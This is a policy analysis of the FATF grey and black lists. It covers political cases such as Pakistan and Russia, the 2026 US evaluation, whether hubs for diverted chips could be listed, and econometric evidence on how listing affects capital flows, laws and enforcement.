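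Friendly governments did protect Pakistan from the black list. In February 2020 the review group recommended keeping it on the grey list, and China, Türkiye and Malaysia supported Pakistan, according to a summary of Indian press reports by SATP, a terrorism-research site. Malaysia, now one of the chip-diversion hubs that worry Washington, has therefore already used its FATF seat to help a friendly government.

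Pakistan was also under pressure because it was about to negotiate a badly needed loan from the International Monetary Fund. The Fund usually expects grey-listed borrowers to make progress on FATF benchmarks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2018) noted. Singapore and the UAE don't borrow from the Fund, so the same FATF demands would put less pressure on them.

### Russia since 2022

Ukraine is not an FATF member, but it belongs to MONEYVAL, a European regional body, which allows it to nominate countries. It has been asking the FATF since April 2022 to blacklist Russia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024).

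The FATF first took the smaller step of barring Russia from its current and future projects in October 2022, as ThePrint's *FATF condemns Russia's invasion of Ukraine, imposes additional restrictions on Moscow* reported. On 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the full-scale invasion, it suspended Russia's membership, saying that Russia's actions contradicted the organisation's core principles. It had never suspended a member before.

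Ukraine then argued that Russia had become a danger to the financial system in the FATF's own terms. According to the ministry statement in Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*, Russia was trading arms and fuel with North Korea in breach of UN sanctions, buying drones from Iran and linking its banks with Iranian ones. Ukraine also accused Russia of letting criminals and terrorist groups move money through its cryptocurrency exchanges. The allegation about North Korea fits the FATF's narrow definition of proliferation financing much better than anything in the chip trade does.

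Moscow replied that there were no objective grounds for a listing. *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists*, a report by the state news agency TASS, stressed that Russia had met all its obligations as a member. The argument has some merit, because the FATF had evaluated Russia fairly favourably in 2019, and an invasion does not in itself show that a country's banks fail to check their customers.

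Before the June 2023 plenary, Russia also threatened India that defence and energy deals would suffer if India did not help block a listing, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained and The Japan Times (2023) published. Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Lobbies Mexico, MidEast to Stave Off New FATF Restrictions* reports that Russia gave similar warnings about trade and investment to Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Mexico and the UAE. The documents don't prove that the threats changed anyone's position, and some of these governments already had good reasons to avoid a breach with Russia.

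The best-documented refusal came in October 2024. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa did not support Ukraine's proposal to blacklist Russia, and Brazil also opposed it, according to Reuters sources cited in RBC-Ukraine's *FATF doesn't add Russia to blacklist, as several countries oppose*. That is enough to block a listing under any published account of FATF's decision rule. South Africa was on the grey list at the time, so a grey-listed member can still help block another country's listing.

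The plenary did repeat a warning that all countries should watch for evasion of the measures taken against Russia, according to Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*. Individual countries and the EU imposed those measures, since Russia can veto UN sanctions on itself. This is a precedent for the FATF to mention evasion of controls that the UN never adopted, but only in a statement that carries no penalty for the countries where the evasion happens.

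After the plenary of October 2026, Russia was still on neither list and its membership was still suspended, according to Vesti.ru's *FATF*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster. The report repeated the Russian financial-intelligence agency's view that the suspension places no restrictions on banks in Russia or abroad. That probably explains why members could agree to suspend Russia but not to list it. The suspension keeps Russia out of FATF meetings, but a listing would also have created work and risk for banks in Mumbai and Dubai. Tom Keatinge, who directs the finance and security centre at RUSI, a London research institute, saw this effect on foreign banks as the practical point of blacklisting. In RUSI's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024), he said that blacklisting would force banks and regulators in indifferent countries to look at the payments they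 handled.

Governments that wanted stronger action against Russia had to act on their own. In 2025 the European Commission added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries. After the FATF refused to blacklist Russia in October 2024, Keatinge called it "fractured" on geopolitics in RUSI's *Ukraine rails against decision to exclude Russia from anti-money laundering blacklist* (2024) and urged the United States and the EU to press harder with sanctions instead.

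### Does political use damage the FATF?

Some observers think the lists already serve powerful members. The Wire's article argues that countries use the FATF as diplomatic leverage, even if their foreign ministries call it a technical body. Pakistani officials similarly complained in 2018 that their country's listing was politically motivated and that the FATF had broken its own procedure (Rana 2018, *Pakistan to go on FATF terror financing list in June*). These claims were not about chips, but someone who accepts them could reasonably ask why the lists should serve other foreign-policy aims but not export controls.

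The opposing view is that the lists work only because banks and governments believe they are about financial crime. If the FATF listed Malaysia for ignoring an American trade rule, a bank in Frankfurt would learn very little about whether Malaysian banks check their customers, and it might take the next listing less seriously. Governments might also stop cooperating with evaluations if they expected a rival to use the results against them. Rana reported that Pakistan thought the 2018 decision could affect its future cooperation.

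Governments tend to defend the FATF's neutrality when it suits them. In 2020 Indian diplomats complained that Pakistan was politicising a technical process, but two years earlier India had reportedly backed China's ambitions in the FATF in exchange for Pakistan's listing. India raised Pakistan again in October 2026, over the activities of Masood Azhar, leader of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, but the FATF's president said that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing, as Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026) reported. One determined member can evidently keep a country under discussion without getting it listed.

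Pakistan's case gives some support to the first view. A political campaign secured the listing, and the FATF suffered no obvious loss of authority. Pakistan complained, then spent four years doing most of what the FATF asked. American pressure determined when the FATF acted, and perhaps whether it acted at all, but the accusation was well within the FATF's remit and there was plenty of evidence for it.

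It is harder to tell whether the refusal to list Russia damaged the FATF. Ukraine's supporters say it did, because a body that cannot list a country trading arms with North Korea looks weak. The governments that opposed a listing could answer that they kept the FATF out of a war. The FATF did not punish a country for failing to enforce another country's trade policy in either case, so the warning that doing so would cost it authority is a prediction, though a plausible one. The warning would apply much less to a hub whose banks really were failing to identify their customers, even if Washington had started looking because of chips.

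### The 2026 evaluation of the United States

A government that presses others on financial crime invites questions about its own record. On 1 December 2026 the FATF published its evaluation of the United States, based on a visit in March. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the US system did well overall, with high or substantial effectiveness on nine of the 11 outcomes and good marks on 30 of the 40 Recommendations.

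The United States got the lowest rating on the other two outcomes. One was supervision of professions outside banking, because American lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents are still exempt from most anti-money-laundering duties. The other was transparency of company ownership, on which the country had also rated low in 2016. The assessors found that state company registries generally do not collect the names of real owners and that the federal register no longer covers domestic companies.

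That gap is recent and deliberate. From January 2024, federal law required tens of millions of companies to report their owners. The Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). The rule now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies first intended. The FATF has asked Washington to end the exemption for American owners, but the Treasury instead plans to delete the information they have already reported.

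None of this brings the United States near the grey list. Its ten poor marks are five short of the threshold, and two low outcomes are far from enough. It goes into enhanced follow-up, with three years to complete a list of key actions. This is easy to confuse with "increased monitoring", the grey list's formal name. The headline of a Turkish news report, Haberler's *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026), mistakenly puts the country under increased monitoring.

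The United States can still nominate countries despite its evaluation. It had the same low rating on ownership when it got Pakistan listed in 2018, but that case concerned terrorist financing, where its own record was strong, and at the time it could still say that it planned to fix its ownership rules. A case over chips would rest largely on front companies and registers full of false owners. A Malaysian delegate could ask why Kuala Lumpur should verify the owner of every electronics trader when Delaware does not have to ask for a name. The United States would be less embarrassed if it relied on refused requests for evidence, because the assessors counted law enforcement among its strengths. Even then, the nominated country could ask how quickly American officials identify the owners of a Delaware company for a foreign prosecutor.

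### Who would object to listing a hub

China let Pakistan's listing through in 2018, which did little harm to its own interests. A listing over chips would be aimed at purchases by Chinese companies, and offering China a post in the FATF probably wouldn't make up for that. China has restricted legal imports of some Nvidia chips, so it might not make much effort to defend smugglers. But it would still have strong reason to prevent a precedent in which the FATF helped enforce American export controls.

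The other votes look little better for Washington. If Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia were listed, the other two could expect to be next, and Brazil opposed listing Russia. The Gulf states objected on Pakistan's behalf in 2018 and would surely do the same for the UAE. The United States would also find it awkward to nominate the UAE over chip diversion just after making it easier for approved buyers there to import chips.

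Thailand is the most exposed of these countries because it has no seat at the FATF. But its record suggests that the FATF does not readily list a hub for the goods that pass through it. In June 2024 a UN report found that Thai banks had played a crucial part in arms purchases by the junta in Myanmar, a country the FATF had blacklisted. Payments for military supplies through one bank, Siam Commercial, had risen from $5 million in 2022 to more than $100 million in 2023, according to The Asset, a financial magazine. Thai banks said they had a clear policy against financing such purchases. Two years after the report, Thailand was still not on the grey list. Perhaps no government asked for a listing, in which case the episode is little evidence of how the plenary would have voted.

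Unless a diversion hub failed its FATF evaluation, the United States would need the kind of bargaining that worked in 2018 to get it listed, and China would be much harder to win over this time. Officials in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur can work this out too, so a threat to nominate their countries for grey-listing over chips alone would probably not worry them much.

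## Statistical studies of grey-listing and money flows

Grey-listing probably reduces the money flowing into an average emerging economy by roughly 1 to 3 per cent of one quarter's GDP around the time of the listing. This is well below the often-quoted 7.6 per cent, and some researchers find no effect. The estimates for rich economies are smaller, and too imprecise to rule out zero.

Most of this research concerns capital inflows, the money foreigners put into a country by lending or by buying companies, shares and bonds. The effect of grey-listing is hard to isolate because the FATF lists countries that tend to have other problems. Greece, for example, joined the list in February 2010, just as its debt crisis was driving investors away. Anyone who simply compared Greek inflows before and after that date would attribute the effect of the crisis to the listing. Researchers therefore have to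 estimate how much money would have come in without the listing, and they disagree mainly about how to do it.

### The IMF estimate of 7.6 per cent

The best-known figure comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). The paper started with quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing. Gaps in the data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Those 28 include Thailand and Indonesia, two of the hubs that now worry BIS, which both joined the list in February 2010.

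Kida and Paetzold examined whether inflows were lower than a country's own record and world conditions would predict, from three quarters before each listing was announced to three quarters after. The possible predictors included exchange rates, credit ratings, US interest rates and growth in the largest economies. With squares, changes over time and combinations of these, there were 2,842 candidate variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

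They chose among them with a machine-learning technique called lasso. It fits a regression but charges a penalty for every variable used, so the coefficients of unhelpful variables shrink to zero and drop out. The method has three steps:

1. Use lasso to find the variables that best predict capital inflows, ignoring the listing.
2. Use lasso again to find the variables that best predict whether a country is being listed.
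3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on the listing, with every variable chosen in either step as a control.

Selecting variables twice matters because a variable can predict inflows weakly but listing strongly. If the researchers left it out, they would wrongly attribute its effect on inflows to the listing.

| Type of inflow | Estimated change, per cent of quarterly GDP | 95 per cent confidence interval |
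|---|---|---|
| All capital inflows | −7.6 | −10.5 to −4.6 |
| Foreign direct investment | −3.0 | −5.0 to −1.0 |
| Shares and bonds | −2.9 | −4.9 to −1.0 |
| Other, mostly loans and trade credit | −3.6 | −4.9 to −2.2 |

The parts add up to more than the total because Kida and Paetzold estimated each one separately, with its own controls. Within the last category, lending to banks fell by 2.0 per cent of GDP, other private flows by 2.4 per cent and official flows by 0.9 per cent. Kida and Paetzold read the confidence interval for total inflows as the range in which most listed countries' losses fell, but confidence intervals here measure uncertainty about the average effect. The spread of losses between countries could be much wider.

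An average fall of 7.6 per cent is surprisingly large, given that the list carries no legal penalty. According to Kida and Paetzold, only a quarter of emerging economies had a worse quarterly drop in inflows during the global financial crisis.

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Listings make up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, or roughly 40 data points. The estimate also changes with the window, from 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side to 8.2 per cent with four. It stayed above 6 per cent when Kida and Paetzold added artificial observations resembling the real listings, but these were based on the same 28 countries and so can't show how listing would affect another country.

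The dates of the listings are also a problem. The FATF listed more than 20 countries in February 2010 alone, so for a large share of the listings the window begins in the spring of 2009, when the world economy was barely out of the crisis. Kida and Paetzold allowed for conditions specific to each year but not to each quarter, so their controls may not have separated the FATF's effect from the effects of an extremely unusual period for global finance.

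### A smaller estimate from 2026

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, is the most detailed study so far. Its capital flow data cover the years 2000 to 2024 and 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed at some point. It also uses the values recorded in payment messages between banks, which cover more countries but only the years 2010 to 2017.

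Their main model is a comparison of each listed country with itself and with everyone else at the same moment:

flow(i,t) = country(i) + quarter(t) + d × listing(i,t) + b × controls(i,t) + error(i,t)

Flow(i,t) is the money entering country i in quarter t, as a percentage of the country's GDP that quarter. The country term is the country's usual level of inflows, and the quarter term accounts for shocks common to all countries, such as a global panic. Listing(i,t) equals one in the few quarters around the FATF's announcement and zero otherwise. The number of interest is d, the average amount by which inflows in those quarters differ from what the rest of the equation predicts.

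Lagarda and Verastegui chose the controls with the double lasso that Kida and Paetzold had used and, separately, with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can pick up complicated relationships. They used the forests to predict each country's inflows and its chance of being in a listing window, then checked whether inflows were lower than predicted when a listing was less expected.

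They also ran a separate test, a "regression discontinuity in time", which looks only at the year before and the year after each listing:

flow(i,t) = country(i) + j × after(i,t) + trend before + trend after + b × controls(i,t) + error(i,t)

This amounts to drawing one straight line through the quarters before the listing and another through the quarters after it, giving most weight to the quarters closest to it. The gap between the lines at the listing date is j. If the listing had no effect, the lines should roughly meet there. The trend lines account for any slow decline already under way, so j captures only the sudden change when the FATF publishes its decision.

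| Method | Bank payments coming in | Capital inflows |
|---|---|---|
| Window average, double lasso | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Window average, random forests | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Jump at the listing date | −1.3 | −1.4 |

All of these figures are percentages of quarterly GDP. Foreign-exchange inflows also fell at the listing date, by 1.2 per cent, though this estimate is less certain. To test whether the drop was a coincidence of timing, Lagarda and Verastegui moved the listing dates at random to other FATF meetings 500 times. The false dates produced changes close to zero, and the real drop was outside the middle 99 per cent of those changes. This is fairly strong evidence that something happened when the lists came out.

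The evidence on money leaving a listed country is less clear. Capital outflows appear to rise by 1 to 2 per cent of quarterly GDP, which would add to the damage. For outgoing bank payments at the listing date, the text reports a rise of about 0.6 per cent, but the detailed tables show a fall of about the same size.

That contradiction is one of several reasons for caution. The estimate for incoming bank payments becomes statistically significant only after Lagarda and Verastegui add controls such as US interest rates. But US rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the quarter term should already account for them and adding them should change nothing. Perhaps the sample or the set of quarter terms changed at the same time. They also report 12,846 observations for capital inflows in the random-forest model, although 86 countries over 100 quarters could supply at most 8,600.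 When they drop countries that the FATF listed more than once, they still find jumps of 1.0 per cent in bank payments and 1.3 per cent in capital inflows, but these are estimated from only 13 and 25 listings respectively.

The gap between 7.6 and 2.6 per cent is too wide to be due to chance, since the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The choice of countries or years cannot explain much of it either, because Lagarda and Verastegui find a fall of only 2.5 per cent in emerging economies alone, and a similar figure for 2010–2017. Much of the gap plausibly comes from the method. Lagarda and Verastegui's model removes shocks common to all countries in each quarter, while Kida and Paetzold's removes them only year by year. This could matter because many listings came in early 2010. The lower figure is the better guide, although the errors in the tables are a reason to treat it as only a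 rough estimate.

### Payments between banks

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, counted payments instead of measuring capital. They used monthly counts of customer payments between each pair of countries from January 2004 to August 2014, taken from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send most international payment instructions. These payments include factories paying foreign suppliers and migrant workers sending money home through a bank.

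Countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments than expected after the FATF listed them, but the number they sent did not consistently change. The severity of the FATF's wording made little difference. Countries that had agreed an action plan lost about 8 per cent of incoming payments, and those given a sterner warning lost about 11 per cent. Payments collapsed only for Iran and North Korea, where the FATF called for countermeasures.

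A chip diverter in a hub has to receive money from the real buyer, so a drop in incoming payments could hinder diversion. But the drop is an average over all payments, and we can't tell from the data whether banks stopped the suspicious payments or the least profitable ones.

Collin and colleagues found that payments fell mainly from countries outside the FATF and from those with weak controls of their own, perhaps because banks there cannot afford extra checks. They found no such drop in payments from the United States and other FATF members, which should have fallen most if large Western banks were punishing listed countries. Payments also fell from countries whose big banks had American branches, which is some sign of pressure from Washington.

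Because the data are counts of messages, a $50 payment counts the same as a $50 million one. A payment that passes through a bank in a third country usually appears as two separate payments, so the records do not show where the money ended up. Some countries also seem to have been receiving more and more payments before they were listed, which makes it harder to know what would have happened without the listing. The researchers still found a fall in payments after allowing for each country's own trend. They found only weak evidence that exports also fell, and none that imports did, which matters for a hub that depends on trade.

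### Why other researchers find little or nothing

Several earlier studies found no consistent effect. According to Kida and Paetzold, Robert Kudrle examined 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little change in their share of offshore banking. In a 2017 article, Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro used yearly data on 126 countries, 29 of them listed, and found faster growth in money leaving for foreign banks but no effect on money coming in. Farias and de Almeida found that foreign direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean fell by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP.

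Yearly data could easily hide an effect of the size that Lagarda and Verastegui report. If inflows drop for two or three quarters and then partly recover, the yearly total may hardly change. The period Kudrle studied also ended before the very large fines that made banks nervous. According to Collin and colleagues, US regulators' fines for money laundering and sanctions offences peaked at about $15 billion in 2014. Banks had much less to fear in 2003.

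In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse, who developed the theory of market enforcement, reported that listing reduced the growth of cross-border bank liabilities by about 15 per cent. The sharpest challenge to this result comes from *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), which re-ran her analysis and found that it used only ten of the 47 listed countries in her data. The statistical software had dropped every observation with a missing control variable.

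Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls but kept the same ten countries, and the effect stayed about the same. They then ran the same model on all 47 countries, and the effect disappeared. The controls had therefore affected the result only by limiting which countries were in the sample. They also tried a different measure, foreign holdings of shares and bonds, and found no effect either.

Their test also has a weakness, because the model with all 47 countries has no controls beyond the country and time terms and may miss a real effect. Lagarda and Verastegui also find nothing significant without controls. They take this as proof that controls are essential, whereas Case-Ruchala and Nance would suspect that adding controls had changed the sample. Running the 2026 model with and without controls on exactly the same observations could settle this. Lagarda and Verastegui did re-estimate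 everything on a common set of countries and quarters, with similar results, but that compares types of flow, not models with and without controls.

Studies also define a listing differently. Some combine the grey list with the black list, or with the much harsher list of "non-cooperative" countries that the FATF ran from 2000 to 2006. Some count every quarter a country spends on the list, and others count only the quarters around the announcement, so a short shock would look negligible in the first kind of study and large in the second.

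Listed countries usually also make reforms, which have their own effects. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Roukny and a third co-author, uses the timing of FATF evaluations to estimate the effects of stronger rules against money laundering. It finds that trade between pairs of countries fell by 4 per cent, mostly in goods that launderers favour, while foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent. If reforms attract investors while the listing repels them, the average effect on investment over several years on the list could be near zero even though both effects are real.

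### Before a listing and after removal

Markets often anticipate a listing, because evaluators visit long before the decision and the government knows roughly how it did. Lagarda and Verastegui find a modest early response, with incoming bank payments already lower by about 0.1 per cent of GDP two quarters before the listing. Their estimated effect was also larger when measured at the first public announcement instead of the formal listing date, at 1.6 per cent instead of 1.3 for bank payments and 1.6 instead of 1.4 for capital. Kida and Paetzold found that money leaving the country surged a few quarters before the listing, possibly because residents knew more than foreigners about what was coming. Collin and colleagues found no early drop in payments.

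A threat may therefore harm a hub before the FATF acts. But all these countries were eventually listed, so we cannot learn from the figures how investors respond to a threat they consider empty. They would probably see an American threat to nominate Singapore that way.

Researchers disagree about how the effects of grey-listing develop over time. In Kida and Paetzold's data, capital inflows dropped and then recovered within about a year, typically while the country was still on the list. They suggest that investors overreacted at first. In the SWIFT data, the fall in payments became clear only after a year or more. Both findings could be right, since a fund manager can sell bonds in a day but a bank may take months to review and close an account.

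Leaving the list seems to reverse only part of the fall in money flows. Lagarda and Verastegui find that at removal, capital inflows rise by 0.9 per cent of quarterly GDP and incoming bank payments by 0.8 per cent, each about 60 per cent of the original fall. Across their models, the recovery ranges from 40 to 70 per cent. They attribute the remaining shortfall to the fixed cost of rebuilding relationships between banks. This explanation is plausible, but the recovery is poorly measured. They give two different standard errors for the rebound in bank payments, and with the larger one the rebound could easily be zero.

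If the recovery is only partial, the FATF has more power over a country that fears being listed than over one already on the list. Avoiding a listing prevents the full loss, while finishing the action plan after being listed recovers only about half of it.

### The cost to Thailand in dollars

Thailand is a reasonable country to apply the estimates to because it is an emerging economy, like most of those in the studies, and the FATF has listed it before. We assume its GDP is $560 billion a year, or $140 billion a quarter.

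| Estimate | Per cent | Share of | Amount for Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagarda and Verastegui, low end | 1.3 | One quarter's GDP | $1.8 billion a quarter |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, high end | 2.6 | One quarter's GDP | $3.6 billion a quarter |
| Kida and Paetzold | 7.6 | One quarter's GDP | $10.6 billion a quarter |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, annualised capital inflows | 0.59 | One year's GDP | $3.3 billion a year |

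Kida and Paetzold's 7.6 per cent refers to quarterly GDP, so applying it to Thailand's annual GDP would give $42.6 billion, four times too much for a quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui's annualised estimate of 0.59 per cent is their quarterly estimate of 2.6 per cent multiplied by the share of GDP that countries produced while on the list, about 23 per cent. It averages listed periods with much longer unlisted ones, so it understates what a country loses in a year on the list. Thailand would lose $14.6 billion over a year if its inflows were lower by 2.6 per cent of GDP in all four quarters. Comparing the 7.6 per cent with the 0.59 per cent makes the studies appear to differ thirteenfold, but their quarterly estimates differ threefold.

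These sums are also reductions in foreign funding, not in income. Borrowers must find the money elsewhere or do without it. Suppose that Thailand lost $3.6 billion of inflows in each of seven quarters, or about $25 billion, and that Thai borrowers replaced it all at home at an interest rate one percentage point higher. The extra interest would be about $250 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of GDP. The true cost would be higher, because some firms would find no replacement and jobs would be lost when factories were cancelled. Still, a finance minister might reasonably consider this unpleasant but bearable.

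### Why a rich financial centre may be different

The average effect comes mostly from emerging economies. In the random-forest model, their capital inflows fell by 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP, compared with 1.2 per cent in advanced economies. For incoming bank payments, the figures were 2.1 and 0.9 per cent. Neither figure for advanced economies is statistically significant. The confidence interval for their capital inflows runs from a loss of about 2.4 per cent to a tiny gain, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one nearly as large as in emerging economies.

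Unlike wealth, openness was associated with larger losses. Countries that trade a lot lost 2.6 per cent in capital inflows, against 2.1 per cent for those that trade less, and the gap was about the same between countries with few restrictions on moving capital and those with many. Singapore is both rich and exceptionally open, but Lagarda and Verastegui split the countries by one characteristic at a time, so their results do not show which would matter more there. The gap between rich and emerging countries is larger than the gaps for openness, which suggests that Singapore would lose less than average, but this is a guess from imprecise numbers.

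Percentages of GDP are also a poor unit for a financial centre, where the money passing through can be far larger than the local economy. A fall of 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP would halve the inflows of a country that normally receives 5 per cent, but would reduce those of a financial centre that normally receives 50 per cent by only a twentieth. If banks instead cut a fixed share of their business, as the SWIFT results might suggest, the centre would lose far more than the other country relative to GDP. None of the studies settles which assumption is better.

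Foreign banks may also have less need for the FATF's opinion about a place they know well. Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude from their results that investors rely on other information. A bank with hundreds of staff in Singapore can check its own customers there, but when it assesses a small bank in Burkina Faso, the FATF's list may be one of its few sources of information.

On the other hand, *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025), a Federal Reserve discussion paper, finds that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Strictly supervised banks may have to act on every warning, including those that banks elsewhere can ignore. The paper covers money-laundering risk in general, not grey-listing, but its finding is a reason not to assume that wealth protects a hub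 from the effects of grey-listing.

Four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November (Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) are emerging economies, so the larger estimates are a fair starting point for them. The IMF also classes the UAE as emerging despite its high income. But Lagarda and Verastegui's table of listings omits the UAE, Malta and Mauritius, three financial centres that the FATF listed between 2020 and 2022. If any of them was in the sample, the model apparently treated it as never listed.

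## Studies of what listing changes in law and enforcement

Grey-listed countries nearly always pass the laws that the FATF asks for, but it is much less certain that they enforce them. Most of the reforms also concern money, so even a transit country that complies might do little to hinder chip diversion.

### Why a list without penalties might change laws

Julia Morse attributes the spread of strong laws against terrorist financing after 2009 to the list that the FATF began publishing in February 2010. Fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001. Only about 20 had strong laws against it by 2009, but more than 100 did by 2015.

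She set out her theory of market enforcement in Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and in a 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*. In a talk about the book, Morse described four steps:

1. Banks need to know which customers are risky, because fines for poor checks came to nearly $2 billion in 2021.
2. Nobody agrees on how to measure a country's risk. The FATF's list is public and precise, and a bank can easily add it to the model it uses to score customers.
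3. Foreign banks then make business with listed countries slower and dearer, or withdraw.
4. Banks in the listed country press their own government for stricter rules, because that is the way off the list.

The fourth step is unusual because banks seldom lobby for more regulation. Morse says bankers are often the ones who raise the alarm, because senior politicians may never have heard of the FATF.

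The third step is uncertain because Case-Ruchala and Nance found that her result on bank lending disappears in the full sample. Their criticism does not affect her separate test of whether countries changed their laws. A government may also reform because it expects banks to withdraw, even if they would not.

Two of Morse's cases suggest that the grey list alone can be too weak to bring about reform. After the Philippines joined it in 2010, foreign banks' lending to the country hardly changed at first, but fell steeply when the FATF later threatened a harsher listing. The companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad then became important advocates of reform. Türkiye was so slow to reform that the FATF had to threaten to suspend its membership.

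### Listed and unlisted countries compared

Morse's main test measures how quickly countries adopted a strong law against terrorist financing. After 60 months, the probability of having one was about 25 per cent for countries that the FATF had not listed and almost 100 per cent for listed countries. Overall, she estimates that a listed country was eight times more likely to adopt such a law. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were much slower than some listed countries.

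Countries where cross-border banking is important complied most quickly, as her theory predicts. These countries may also have more capable finance ministries, which would produce the same pattern.

The comparison may overstate the effect of listing, because the FATF chooses countries whose controls are weak. In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that were never listed already had strong laws on terrorist financing, and none of the countries that were later listed did. The listed countries therefore had more room to improve, and some of their improvement would probably have happened without listing.

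The choice of which law to study makes the problem worse. Criminalising terrorist financing is one of the FATF's core requirements, so lacking a good law helped put countries on the list, and passing one helped get them off. It is not very surprising that nearly all of them passed one. The difference might have been much smaller for a requirement the FATF cared less about.

Still, listing probably does affect laws. In the eight years after the September 11 attacks, none of the countries that the FATF later listed passed a strong law. Almost all of them did so within about five years of the first list. Weak governments would normally be slower to reform than strong ones, so the reversal is hard to explain without the list. The factor of eight may well be too high, though, and it is weak evidence of how listing would affect a hub that already has the laws.

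### Good laws, weaker results

In April 2022 the FATF reviewed its evaluations since 2013 and reported "huge progress" on laws and regulations. It found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 Recommendations (A&O Shearman, *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards*, 2022). For the basic duty to make money laundering a crime, the figure is 96 per cent (Nershi, *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, 2024).

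Enforcement lags far behind the law. Nershi points to leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank, which showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Nearly every country now has a law against terrorist financing, the subject of Morse's test. But a 2025 FATF study, reported in Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, found that nearly 70 per cent of the countries assessed have major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting offenders.

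The current evaluation round has the same gap. The table gives the effectiveness ratings most relevant to front companies and suspicious payments, from the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026), as of 26 May 2026.

| Country | Supervision of banks | Supervision of other professions | Company ownership | Financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Substantial | Moderate | High | Moderate |
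| Belgium | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Italy | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Latvia | Substantial | Moderate | High | High |
| Malaysia | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Serbia | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate |
| Singapore | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial |

Six of the seven countries supervise company-formation agents and other professions only moderately well.

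Malaysia is the clearest example of a gap between law and enforcement. By 2025 its laws were at least "largely compliant" with all 40 FATF Recommendations, including the one on company ownership, according to FinTech Global's *Malaysia's AML reforms under the FATF spotlight in 2025*. But it is still rated only moderately effective at making ownership transparent in practice. That rating may improve, since the FATF had noted that some of the reforms were too recent to judge. According to AMLP Forum's *FATF/APG finds Malaysia has strengthened its AML/CFT/CPF system*, Malaysia was also only moderately effective at turning investigations into prosecutions and at recovering criminal money outside a few major cases such as 1MDB, the looted state investment fund.

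Mothership (2026) reported that assessors rated Singapore substantially effective on seven of the 11 outcomes and moderately effective on four, including company ownership. In both hubs, then, the assessors found a weakness that would help a diverter who hides behind a front company. But moderate ratings are common, and the change that listing most reliably produces is new laws, from which neither government has much left to gain.

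The gap also exists in countries that have not been on the list. Belgium has never been listed, yet its evaluation found inaccurate ownership data, uneven supervision and little use of penalties, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's 2025 mutual evaluation of Belgium*. Serbia, which was on the list from 2018 to 2019, now does about as well as Italy. Serbia alone cannot show that listing improves enforcement. A proper test would compare progress in many listed countries with progress in unlisted countries that started from the same ratings.

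### Asking thousands of agents for an anonymous company

The FATF's rules require agents who form companies to find out who their clients are. In the early 2010s, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients to test whether agents do this. Their experiment, described in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), bears directly on how easily a chip diverter could get a front company.

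Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* describes an experiment in which researchers invented 21 clients and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. Each email asked the firm to set up a company confidentially, and the researchers varied the wording at random. In the plain version, the client came from a rich country with little corruption. Another version added that the FATF requires identification. Others mentioned legal penalties, offered to pay extra, or made the client look like a corrupt official or a possible financier of terrorism. A firm that followed the rules would have demanded notarised photo identification.

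The firms outside the United States replied as follows:

| Reply | Plain email (1,118 sent) | Email mentioning the FATF (391 sent) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for proper identification | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Asked for some identification | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Asked for none | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 48.6% |

Mentioning the FATF made no detectable difference. Requests for proper identification fell slightly, but the change was well within what chance would produce. Given the sample sizes, an improvement of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely. Mentioning penalties as well did not help either. Across the whole experiment, 48 per cent of replies failed to demand proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no documents at all.

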